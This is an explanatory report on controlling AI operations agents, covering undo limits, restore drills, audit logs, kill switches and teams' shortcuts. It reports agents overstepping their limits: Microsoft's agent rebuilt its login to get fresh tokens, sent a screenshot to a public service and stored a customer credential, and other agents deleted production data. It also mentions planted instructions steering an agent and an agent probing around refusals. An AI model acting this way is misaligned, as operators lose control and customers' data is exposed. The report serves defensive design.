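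*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state. A complete record of that state must exist, whoever is undoing the action must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. The paper distinguishes restoration from compensation, such as a refund, which brings things to an acceptable state at a known cost.

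Waghmare and Sufi also graded 536 tools that agents can use through MCP. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings proposed by an AI, his ratings matched only 75. For 67 of the others, he chose a higher grade, meaning harder to undo. A team should therefore test a tool's undo procedure instead of trusting a published label.

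Few agent systems can reverse the effects of their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, describes rollback as the rarest capability, and reversing outside effects, such as payments, as even rarer. According to *POLAR* (2026), some repair agents, such as STRATUS, keep a stack of their actions and can undo them one by one. Undoing a configuration change still leaves outside effects, such as sent emails, in place.

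The shop has to limit these effects before they happen. Its email tool can hold the agent's messages for ten minutes so an engineer can cancel them, and its refund tool can cap the total the agent may pay in an hour. Neither measure helps with disclosure, so the agent should have access only to the data it needs.

### A restore drill

An untested backup may be empty, incomplete or encrypted with a missing key. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* suggests a drill in which an engineer restores a copy into a temporary database, compares each table's row count with production, and looks at some recent records. The engineer then records how long the restore took and how old the copy was, which are the real recovery time and recovery point.

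Railway's example puts the temporary database on the production server. That is an easy first test, but it uses capacity that customers need and doesn't show whether the team could recover without that server. The shop restores into an empty, isolated account instead.

Every night, a program restores the newest copy and checks it. Google recommends automating these tests because people tend to do tedious manual ones rarely and badly. Every three months, an engineer who didn't set up the backups also rebuilds the whole checkout from the written instructions while a colleague times her. The agent takes no part in the restore, because it would need credentials for the backup account. The drill passes only if all of these checks do:

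| Check | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| Age of the copy | Five minutes or less |
| Data | Order counts match production at the time of the copy, and a sample of charges all have the right orders |
| Recovery time | Checkout works within four hours of the first alarm |
| Application | A test purchase succeeds, with real payments and emails switched off |
| Isolation | The agent's role and an engineer's administrator role both fail to delete a disposable test copy in the backup account |

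Practicing recovery helped Google in February 2011, when Gmail lost a significant amount of users' data and engineers had to restore it from tape. They had simulated such a loss many times, so they could estimate how long the work would take. They recovered more than 99% of the data before the estimated completion time and restored the remaining accounts within several hours of it.

### Whether good recovery justifies wider authority

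*GoEX* (2024) argues that people can often judge an action more easily after seeing its result than before it runs, so they could let agents act first if they can undo the action or be sure that the damage is limited. This argument is somewhat persuasive, since people approve many dangerous commands without noticing the danger. An engineer may miss the error in a proposed migration but immediately notice that a page is blank.

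The argument holds only if someone notices the mistake in time, which is unlikely when corruption is slow, and if restoring does little harm. A 30-minute restore causes 3,600 failed orders, which uses about 69% of the shop's monthly error budget, and a four-hour restore uses more than five months' worth. If wider authority leads to one such restore a month, the shop may be worse off even if it never loses a record.

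Undoing an action can also destroy work that people have done since. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, restoring a saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edit in all eight cases. Merging the changes instead kept the later edit in all eight, but in the four where both edits touched the same line, it left the agent's mistake for a person to resolve. In a database test, undoing the creation of a table made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but deleted a row that someone had since added. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command isn't enough to justify autonomy.

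An agent with wider authority may also be able to change the recovery system. For example, an agent that can change every setting on a database can turn off deletion protection and backups before making a mistake they were meant to prevent or repair.

The shop gives the agent more freedom only where its actions can be undone quickly and completely. The agent may run any migration on a disposable database branch with fake customer data, because discarding the branch affects nobody. In production, it may delete abandoned shopping baskets through a tool that hides them for 60 days first. During that time, an engineer can restore them with one command, and the agent has no permission to shorten the delay.

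## Recording what the agent did and stopping it

After an incident, an engineer has to find out what the agent did before she can repair the damage properly. An audit trail is a record of this that the agent can't alter. It includes which agent acted, which model version it ran, who or what started the task, and what text and data the model received. It also includes which credential the agent used, who approved the action and what changed as a result.

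One log rarely contains all of this. The cloud provider's log shows which credential made a call but not what led to it. The agent's journal shows the steps before the call, and the approval record shows what a person agreed to.

### Call logs and journals on AWS

CloudTrail records each call and the caller's identity, including the account and access key (AWS gives a sample entry). It also records who sent a request to AWS DevOps Agent, when, and from which network address. An investigator needs both kinds of entry because the agent's later calls appear under its own role, not the requester's name.

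The agent's journal contains every reasoning step and action, along with the chat messages from the investigation. According to AWS, the agent can't change existing entries, so an attacker's planted instructions can't make it erase the record of its actions. AWS's *JournalRecord* lists an entry's fields, which include the time, a reference to the user, free-form content and an execution ID. That ID identifies one run of the agent, and *ListJournalRecords* describes how a program can use it to fetch all the entries for that run.

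The shop's own agent runs outside this service, so the shop keeps a journal in the same format. The program around the model writes the entries and sends them to a separate account where the agent has no permissions. If the agent wrote them itself, it could add false ones.

### One action in three records

When the on-call engineer approves the agent's request to enlarge the orders database and the credential broker makes the change, the joined entry looks like this:

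```text
CLOUDTRAIL
eventTime        03:12:08Z
eventName        ModifyDBInstance
userIdentity     agent-storage-role, session run-8841
accessKeyId      ASIAEXAMPLE4821
sourceIPAddress  203.0.113.24
request          orders database, storage 600 GB
errorCode        none

A journal entry can record which model an agent used, what input it received and what content resulted. For example, the entry for run-8841 lists the model as ops-model-2026-09-14 with prompt version 31, and the user reference as the monitoring system and INC-2291. The input was a low-disk alert showing 0 GB free at 03:01Z, and the recorded content was "Disk full. Request increase to 600 GB."

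APPROVAL
executionId      run-8841
approver         on-call engineer, own login
decided          03:12:02Z, valid until 03:27Z
allowed          orders database, 500 to 600 GB, once

MEASURED EFFECT
03:15:10Z        600 GB available; orders succeeding
```

The Z after each time means UTC. An engineer who compares these times with chat messages in Irish summer time has to allow for an hour's difference.

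`eventName` and `request` show the exact call, which matches the change the engineer allowed. `userIdentity` shows the role and the session name. Whenever the broker obtains credentials, it uses the run number as the session name, which links the AWS call to the journal and the approval. The agent must not be able to choose the name, or it could attribute a call to another run.

The access key starts with `ASIA`, as AWS's temporary keys do. A permanent key would start with `AKIA` and would mean that something other than the broker had made the call. The network address should be the broker's. There is no error code, so AWS accepted the request, but that doesn't prove the disk grew, so the shop adds a measurement from its monitoring system.

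In the journal, `model` is a dated version because a model's behaviour can change between versions. The shop also records the prompt version. `userReference` is the monitoring system because no person started this run, so an investigator who wants to know why the agent was running asks whoever set up the alert. `input` contains what the model received, and `content` contains the reason it gave.

The approval names an individual engineer, not a shared account. She approved one change to one database six seconds before the call. If the request had been for 6,000 GB, the joined records would show that it didn't match the approval, although the broker should have blocked it first.

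### Azure's records and borrowed credentials

Azure SRE Agent automatically writes nine types of event to Application Insights, Azure's monitoring store. These events include the input and output of every tool call, the model used for each step, approval decisions, and whether the agent handled an incident in Review or Autonomous mode. All events from one request share a `TraceId`. Changes to the agent, its identity or its log store appear separately in the Azure Activity Log.

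Microsoft's example of a model ID is `gpt-4o`, a name that has covered several dated versions. Its documentation doesn't list the fields of an approval event. A team should approve one harmless action and check that the log identifies the exact model version and the approver.

It is harder to tell who ran a command when the agent borrows an administrator's credentials. Azure's other logs may show the administrator as the caller, so the investigator has to find the agent's matching command and the approval to see that she didn't type it herself. Microsoft stores the borrowed token in encrypted form on the approval record, which makes that record sensitive.

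Tracing an agent's actions to a particular investigation is harder across clouds. Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a collection of product posts, describes an agent that can now investigate AWS accounts. In AWS's CloudTrail logs, the agent's session name starts with `AzureSREAgent-` but is the same for every investigation. If two investigations query an account at once, an engineer has to compare the log's timestamps with Azure's records to tell them apart.

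When one agent hands work to another, operations teams have another step to trace. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* (2026) reports that a new service, AWS IAM for Agents, gives every agent and sub-agent its own verifiable identity.

### Gaps in the records

Google's agents log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for choosing an action and their confidence. Recording the agents' actions lets people fully audit what they did, but the logged reasoning can omit something that influenced a decision. If a planted delivery note led the agent to restart a server, the logged reason might only be "high memory use". Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that exposing this reasoning and recording the actions makes every autonomous decision fully auditable. The logged reasoning is still better evidence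 than the PocketOS agent's confession, because the model writes it before acting and then works from it.

An engineer can test a suspected cause by running the same model on the saved input, with fake tools that change nothing. Because a model's output varies, she runs it ten times with the note and ten times without. If the agent proposes the restart nine times with the note and once without, the note very probably contributed. This test requires the full input and the exact model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

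Keeping the full input is also risky because tool outputs can contain passwords and customers' addresses. Microsoft says Azure's telemetry includes the URL of every outbound call. This helps an investigator find leaked data, but a URL can also contain a password. The shop masks known secrets before writing to the main journal. It keeps the complete inputs for 30 days in a separate store that only two investigators can open.

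Cloud audit logs don't record every action. By default, CloudTrail records when a storage bucket is deleted but not when individual files in it are read or deleted. To log these "data events", a team has to turn them on and pay for them. On Google Cloud, a team may have to enable Data Access logs before reads appear. Neither service records SQL commands inside a database. If the agent deletes 200 orders with a `DELETE` statement, only the database's own audit log or the agent's journal will show it.

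CloudTrail's 90-day history is also too short for investigating slow corruption. The shop therefore uses a trail, which continuously copies events to a locked storage bucket in another account. The shop's organization-level rule already prevents anyone but the recovery role from deleting the trail or stopping the recording. The rule should also deny `cloudtrail:PutEventSelectors` and `cloudtrail:UpdateTrail`, which can narrow what the trail records or redirect it.

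### Alerts on unusual behaviour

If nobody monitors a log, it is useful only after the damage is done. Even an alert may come too late to stop a single bad request. CloudTrail usually delivers its records a few minutes after the call, and the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Alerts are more useful when they detect an early sign, such as a series of refusals or the start of a long series of mistakes.

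| Alert | What it may mean | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's first attempt to delete a kind of resource | It has the wrong target or too many permissions | An engineer gave it a new task |
| The agent's credential used from a new network address | Someone has stolen it | The shop moved the agent to another cluster |
| An engineer's credential used from the agent's machine | The agent has found a stray token | An engineer logged in there to fix something |
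| Three denied calls in ten minutes | The agent is looking for a way around a refusal | A policy change broke a permitted read |
| A production change with no matching approval or journal entry | Something bypassed the broker | One of the logs is late |

The threshold for denied calls determines how many false alarms the team gets. Suppose the agent makes 20 calls every ten minutes and 1% of them are denied for harmless reasons. Alerting after two denials in ten minutes would cause two or three false alarms a day, while alerting after three would cause about one a week. These figures assume the denials are independent, but one broken policy can produce dozens, so the shop groups repeated denials of the same call into one alert.

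The broker can count its own refusals without waiting for CloudTrail. The shop still needs CloudTrail to log calls made with a stray token, because those never pass through the broker.

### Stopping the agent

Some alerts should stop the agent before anyone reads them. Google requires rate limits and automatic circuit breakers for each agent, to prevent runaway loops and excessive use of resources. An agent that repeats the same log query every second can overload the logging service even if every query succeeds, so the shop's breaker counts calls as well as failed repairs.

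Google's engineers have a "Red Button" in Actus, the service that carries out the agents' repairs. It can pause all agent actions already under way, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission (acting without approval) from every agent. Withdrawing L3 is the mildest option, because the agents can still investigate and propose repairs for people to approve. It suits a large, confusing outage in which engineers still want help with diagnosis.

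Delta Air Lines built its own kill switch for the gateway in front of its agents. MarketBeat reports that the switch is designed to block traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. Scores can show that an agent is getting worse, but a single disastrous command might not change them in time, so a team also needs a manual switch.

At the shop, the on-call engineer stops the agent in this order:

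1. **Block new actions.** One setting makes the broker refuse every request and stop issuing credentials. She also pauses the agent's scheduled tasks and its open pull requests.
2. **Deal with actions under way.** She lists them from the journal and decides whether to cancel each one or let it finish.
3. **Revoke sessions.** She adds a rule to the agent's roles that denies every session issued before that moment. If the agent has borrowed an administrator's credentials, she revokes those too.
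4. **Confirm the state of production.** She compares the running system with its description in the repository, lists unfinished changes and assigns each one to a person. She saves the journal before anyone deletes the agent's container.

Blocking the agent at the broker comes first because it takes effect immediately, whereas revoking access at the cloud provider can take minutes. An agent that makes a change every two seconds could make 210 more in seven minutes.

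Ending the agent's program is not enough to stop every operation it has started. Once AWS has accepted a request to enlarge or delete a database, AWS carries it out even if the program that sent it has ended. A long database command can also continue after the program disconnects.

### When stopping halfway does more harm

Google wants every agent action to be "highly interruptible", but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain what happens to a change that is half finished when someone presses the Red Button. The best response depends on the action:

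| Action under way | If it stops now | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting files one at a time | The remaining files survive | Cancel immediately |
| Restarting instances in turn | One instance may stay down | Finish the current instance, then stop |
| Switching to the standby database | The main database has stopped and the standby hasn't started, so every order fails | Finish the switch |
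| Converting order totals in place | Some totals are in euros and others in cents | Usually finish |

Suppose the pipeline is running a migration that the agent wrote and an engineer approved. It converts the totals of six million orders from euros to cents, in batches, and takes ten minutes. The shop has paused refunds while it runs. Halfway through, an engineer sees an unrelated alert and stops everything the agent has started.

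Three million orders now have totals in cents. If the shop turns refunds back on with the old program, which reads totals as euros, a customer returning a €40 order from the converted half will receive €4,000. Running the migration again from the start would convert the first half twice and cause the same error under the new program. Letting the migration finish would have kept refunds paused for only five more minutes.

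If the migration itself is faulty, for example because it multiplies totals by 1,000 instead of 100, each further batch adds to the damage. The engineer should then cancel it rather than let it finish, and restore the old totals.

A better design writes the converted totals to a new column and leaves the old one unchanged, which avoids the dilemma. The engineer can then stop the migration at any batch without affecting refunds, and a later run can skip the orders that already have a new total. For changes that can't work this way, the shop requires the author to list safe stopping points in the pull request. The stop button offers "stop now" and "stop at the next safe point".

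### Rehearsing the stop

Every three months, an engineer who didn't build the stop button uses it without warning while the agent restarts disposable instances in staging. A colleague measures the time from the button press to the agent's last successful call in CloudTrail. The drill passes if all of these hold:

- The broker refuses the next request, and no call succeeds more than five seconds after the press.
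- The restart under way finishes, and the next one doesn't begin.
- A credential issued before the stop fails when the colleague tries it directly.
- The agent's scheduled tasks stay off overnight.
- The engineer can list every unfinished change from the journal alone.

She repeats the drill with the company's chat system and normal login switched off, since an outage may take them down too. The shop also rehearses stopping a migration on a copy of the orders database that contains invented customers. It stops the migration once at a safe point and once in the middle of a batch, and checks that the totals are still consistent.

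Engineers may hesitate to stop an agent if they fear blame for a false alarm or don't know how to restart it. Any on-call engineer at the shop can therefore stop the agent without permission, but restarting it takes two people. They first check the unfinished changes, then let the agent read production again, and restore its right to make changes only after they have found the cause of the problem.

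## Where teams loosen the controls for speed

Most of these controls make somebody wait in order to prevent accidents. A team with a deadline notices the waiting every day but not the accidents it avoided, so it starts making exceptions.

### The usual shortcuts

| Shortcut | Pressure behind it | What still limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running the agent under an engineer's login | It works at once, with no role to design | Organization-level rules, if there are any |
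| Keeping administrator rights after an incident | Follow-up work remains, and asking again takes time | Organization-level rules, if there are any |
| Approving actions automatically | Requests interrupt people who nearly always say yes | The agent's own permissions and rate limits |
| Merging without review | Changes arrive faster than people can read them | Automated checks, the canary and the pipeline's permissions |
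| Exempting a coding agent on a laptop as "only development" | The controls slow down work that seems harmless | The permissions of every credential on the laptop |
| Writing wildcard permissions | One asterisk ends a day of access errors | Organization-level rules, if there are any |

Suppose the shop's agent gets an "access denied" error when it tries to read the orders database's settings. An engineer adds the missing permission, the next attempt fails because another is missing, and by late afternoon she allows all RDS actions (`rds:*`) on every resource. The errors stop, but the agent can now turn off the database's automatic backups, and the shop's organization-level rule doesn't prevent this.

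The laptop exemption confuses the task with the credentials, a difference that cost PocketOS its production database.

### How common the shortcuts are

The most evidence is for merging without review. Human review declined sharply at the software company that He and colleagues studied. Faros, which sells tools for managing AI coding, has two years of data from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development*, Faros found that pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%, and that the chance of a production incident per merged change more than tripled. The 31.3% is a growth rate, so it doesn't measure how many changes skip review, and the figures don't show that missing reviews caused the incidents.

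Evidence on automatic approval is weaker. Playtech's *Inteligența artificială scrie cod în câteva minute* cites a 2026 survey by PagerDuty, which sells incident-response software, in which 44% of organizations required a person to step in when AI repairs problems that affect customers. Some of the other 56% may not use AI for repairs at all, so the figure doesn't show how many let it act alone.

Temporal (2026), which sells software for running agents, surveyed more than 550 engineers and managers, mostly in the US, in April and May. Daily use of agents had risen from 47% to 81% in a year. About 86% trusted the agents' output at least somewhat, although 41% ran into agent-related problems every day. These answers show why a team might want fewer controls, but they don't show which controls teams have dropped.

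Excessive permissions were already normal in ordinary automation, as the GitHub workflow study that Parkinson and colleagues cite found.

The best evidence on the downsides of speed comes from DORA, Google's long-running research programme on software delivery. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer et al., 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses from June and July of that year (Google, 2025). Throughput is how much change a team gets into production, and stability is how rarely those changes need fixing.

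| DORA survey | Throughput as AI use rises | Stability as AI use rises |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Falls about 1.5% for each 25% increase in AI adoption | Falls about 7.2% for each 25% increase in AI adoption |
| 2025 | Rises | Still falls |

Encore, a software vendor, compares the two years this way. Google Cloud (2025) explains the pattern by arguing that more changes lead to more instability when teams lack strong automated tests, mature version control and fast feedback. The surveys rely on self-reports, show correlation rather than causation, and cover software delivery in general, not operations agents. Google also sells AI coding tools, though that would give it little reason to exaggerate the instability.

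A typical team that drops a control may take on the risk without delivering much faster. In data on 28 million pipeline runs from CircleCI, a pipeline vendor, average throughput rose 59% in a year. But almost all of the gain went to the top 5% of teams, according to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*.

### Amazon loosens and tightens

Amazon pushed its engineers to use AI tools while it was still working out the safeguards. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a November memo that made Kiro the company's recommended tool. Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind Amazon's shopping site, co-signed the memo. TelecomLive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*, citing the Financial Times, reports a target of 80% of developers using AI for coding at least once a week.

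Amazon first tightened its controls after Kiro reportedly deleted an AWS environment in December. It announced mandatory peer review for production access in a statement that Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates to 20 February. Quinn, a consultant and frequent critic of AWS, objects that reviews need people and that Amazon had been laying off thousands of employees. Amazon disputes that job cuts led to more outages.

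In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. During the longest, on 5 March, customers couldn't check out or see prices for nearly six hours. The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems* reports that orders in North America fell by 99% and that Amazon lost about 6.3 million of them. Internal documents reportedly attributed the outage to a production change that had skipped the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders in an earlier incident, and the documents reportedly listed its AI assistant Q as a main contributor.

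Treadwell called engineers to a meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports that the briefing note described a "trend of incidents" involving "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. The note also listed new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the newspaper's report that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting.

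The Financial Times also reported that Treadwell's note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* and Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* both present the rule as fact. But Amazon told Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, that these engineers don't need senior approval, and it called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false.

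In the same statement, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems let one person's error spread further than it should have. Both explanations can be true, since the advice prompted the error and a missing control made it larger. Narrowing the tool's credentials wouldn't have helped, because a person made the change, but a review by someone who knew the system might have.

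Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that engineers working on these systems must document each change and have two people review it before deploying it. Some teams had reportedly skipped or relaxed the two-reviewer step before the reset. The reported rules cover changes by people as well as by AI, which may be why Amazon can deny having a special rule for AI even though its engineers face stricter approval.

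The pressure to use AI continued. In May, Roytburg's *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026) described reports that employees were giving Amazon's internal AI tool trivial tasks to climb a leaderboard of AI use. Amazon had told them the ranking wouldn't affect performance reviews, but some suspected managers watched it. Amazon later closed the leaderboard, saying it had achieved its purpose. Employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and waste, and one admitted cheating after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

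None of this shows that the push to use AI caused the outages. The reported failure in the largest one was a skipped approval, which could have happened with any change.

### The case for fewer gates

Too many gates also do harm. In an illustration from Microsoft, an agent diagnoses a fault in five minutes and an engineer takes ten more to apply the fix by hand. The shop would lose 1,200 orders in those ten minutes. People who get frequent approval requests learn to approve them without reading, and a rule provides less protection than its wording implies if teams routinely skip it, as some at Amazon reportedly did.

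In an August 2026 post titled *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, Microsoft argues that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still running the system, one click at a time. It proposes giving the agent wide freedom inside an environment whose limits the agent can't change. Three episodes from the company's own Azure SRE Agent support this:

- When its GitHub token expired, the agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for later use.
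- The agent had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it uploaded the image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It found a customer's credential in a repository, quoted it in its findings and stored it in memory with a note never to use it.

Approval gates would have helped little in either episode. A person completed the login in the first, and someone asked to approve "read the screenshot" in the second would probably have agreed.

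Microsoft now runs the agent's code in a small virtual machine, separate from the program that enforces policy. That machine can't reach outside addresses unless the policy allows them, and it never holds a real credential. The user's role determines which tools, memory and credentials are available in the session, so a user with few rights can't gain more through the agent. Microsoft is also testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model receives it.

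Despite the post's title, Microsoft still restricts the agent itself, with narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval for production changes. A sandbox can't block a harmful restart while allowing a useful one, because both use the same permitted route. Distinguishing them depends on the risk-scoring guard, which Microsoft hasn't finished. The post gives no measurements. Its examples are good evidence for letting an agent work freely inside a sandbox, but weak evidence for letting it change production unattended.

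Customers also have to check that the boundary is switched on. Microsoft's post describes outbound traffic as blocked by default, but in June 2026 Microsoft's product documentation listed "Unrestricted" as the default network mode. The same page recommends that mode only for short-term development or testing without sensitive data. The two pages may describe different layers, or the default may have changed, so a team can check by trying to send a harmless file out. Microsoft also found that an MCP server could silently expand the tools it offered after a team had connected it, a gap the company says it has closed.

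### Which shortcuts remove the last limit

To judge a shortcut, a team can assume the agent will attempt the most harmful action available to it, then identify the system that would block that action. If only the prompt or the model's judgment would prevent it, the shortcut removes the last enforced limit.

Automatic approval passes this test when the agent's role allows only small, reversible actions. The shop's agent may restart an instance unattended because the rate limit still applies. Merging changes without review passes for settings that the pipeline keeps within a safe range, but not for a file where a change could delete a database. Exempting agents on laptops passes if they run in a container with no production credentials.

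Giving an agent an administrator's login is usually unsafe, whether the agent borrows it or keeps it after an incident. An organization-level rule may still block the worst deletions, but it leaves many harmful changes possible. Letting an agent use a person's login can be safe if the tool is read-only. Microsoft offers a debugging agent in the Azure Container Apps portal that works under the developer's own identity. It can't change anything, asks before it reads, keeps the developer's credentials in the browser, and runs in a sandbox that Azure deletes afterward. The developer doesn't have to set up a role, and the agent is still restricted by a limit outside the model.

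Shortcuts can also undermine each other when each removes a control that the other relies on. Suppose one engineer at the shop turns on automatic approval because the agent's role is narrow. A month later, a colleague widens the role to fix some access errors, wrongly assuming that a person still approves every action.

### Making exceptions visible

The shop therefore keeps a register of exceptions in its version-controlled repository, where the agent can't approve changes. One entry looks like this:

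```text
Exception     EX-17: no human review for product-page cache times
Applies to    Agent's pull requests that change only this setting
Reason        Reviews take ten hours a month
Owner         Lead of the product-page team
Still holds   Pipeline rejects values outside 1 to 30 minutes
Expires       After 30 days, on a weekday at 10:00
Measure       Review hours saved; changes reversed
```

The exception's owner is a named person whose team would have to repair any damage. If she leaves, the exception ends unless someone else accepts it. The "Still holds" entry lists the limit that is still enforced, and any later request to loosen it needs her agreement. These requirements would have exposed the conflict between automatic approval and the wider role.

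Software should enforce the expiry date, since people ignore calendar reminders. The shop's pipeline reads the register and requires review again when the entry expires. On AWS, an engineer can put a permission's end date in the policy itself with the `aws:CurrentTime` condition, as long as no other rule allows the same action without a date. The expiry falls on a weekday morning so that somebody is at work if anything breaks.

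Engineers won't register every shortcut, so a nightly program looks for wildcard permissions, administrator rights older than a day, automatic-approval rules and unreviewed merges. It reports any unregistered exception to the team that owns the system, which can register or remove it. If the team does neither within three days, the program removes the exception unless that would interrupt a service.

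The benefit has to be a result the team wanted, such as time saved or orders kept. Amazon's leaderboard measured how much people used AI, and employees responded by using it more for trivial tasks. Suppose that in the 30 days before exception EX-17, the shop's engineers reviewed 60 cache changes at ten minutes each and later reversed two. During the exception, the agent made 66 changes and engineers reversed five. The shop would have saved 11 hours of review and spent perhaps an hour and a half on the three extra reversals.

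The exception looks worthwhile, although there is too little data to tell whether review was preventing mistakes. A difference at least this large would appear about one time in four even if review had no effect. The owner can renew the exception for another 30 days and combine the results. After three renewals, the shop either makes the exception permanent or ends it.

This method doesn't detect the risk of rare disasters. A wildcard permission may save time every month for two years and then let an agent disable the backups, and no 30-day measurement would have shown the risk. The shop therefore refuses any exception whose "Still holds" line would be empty, however much time it saves.
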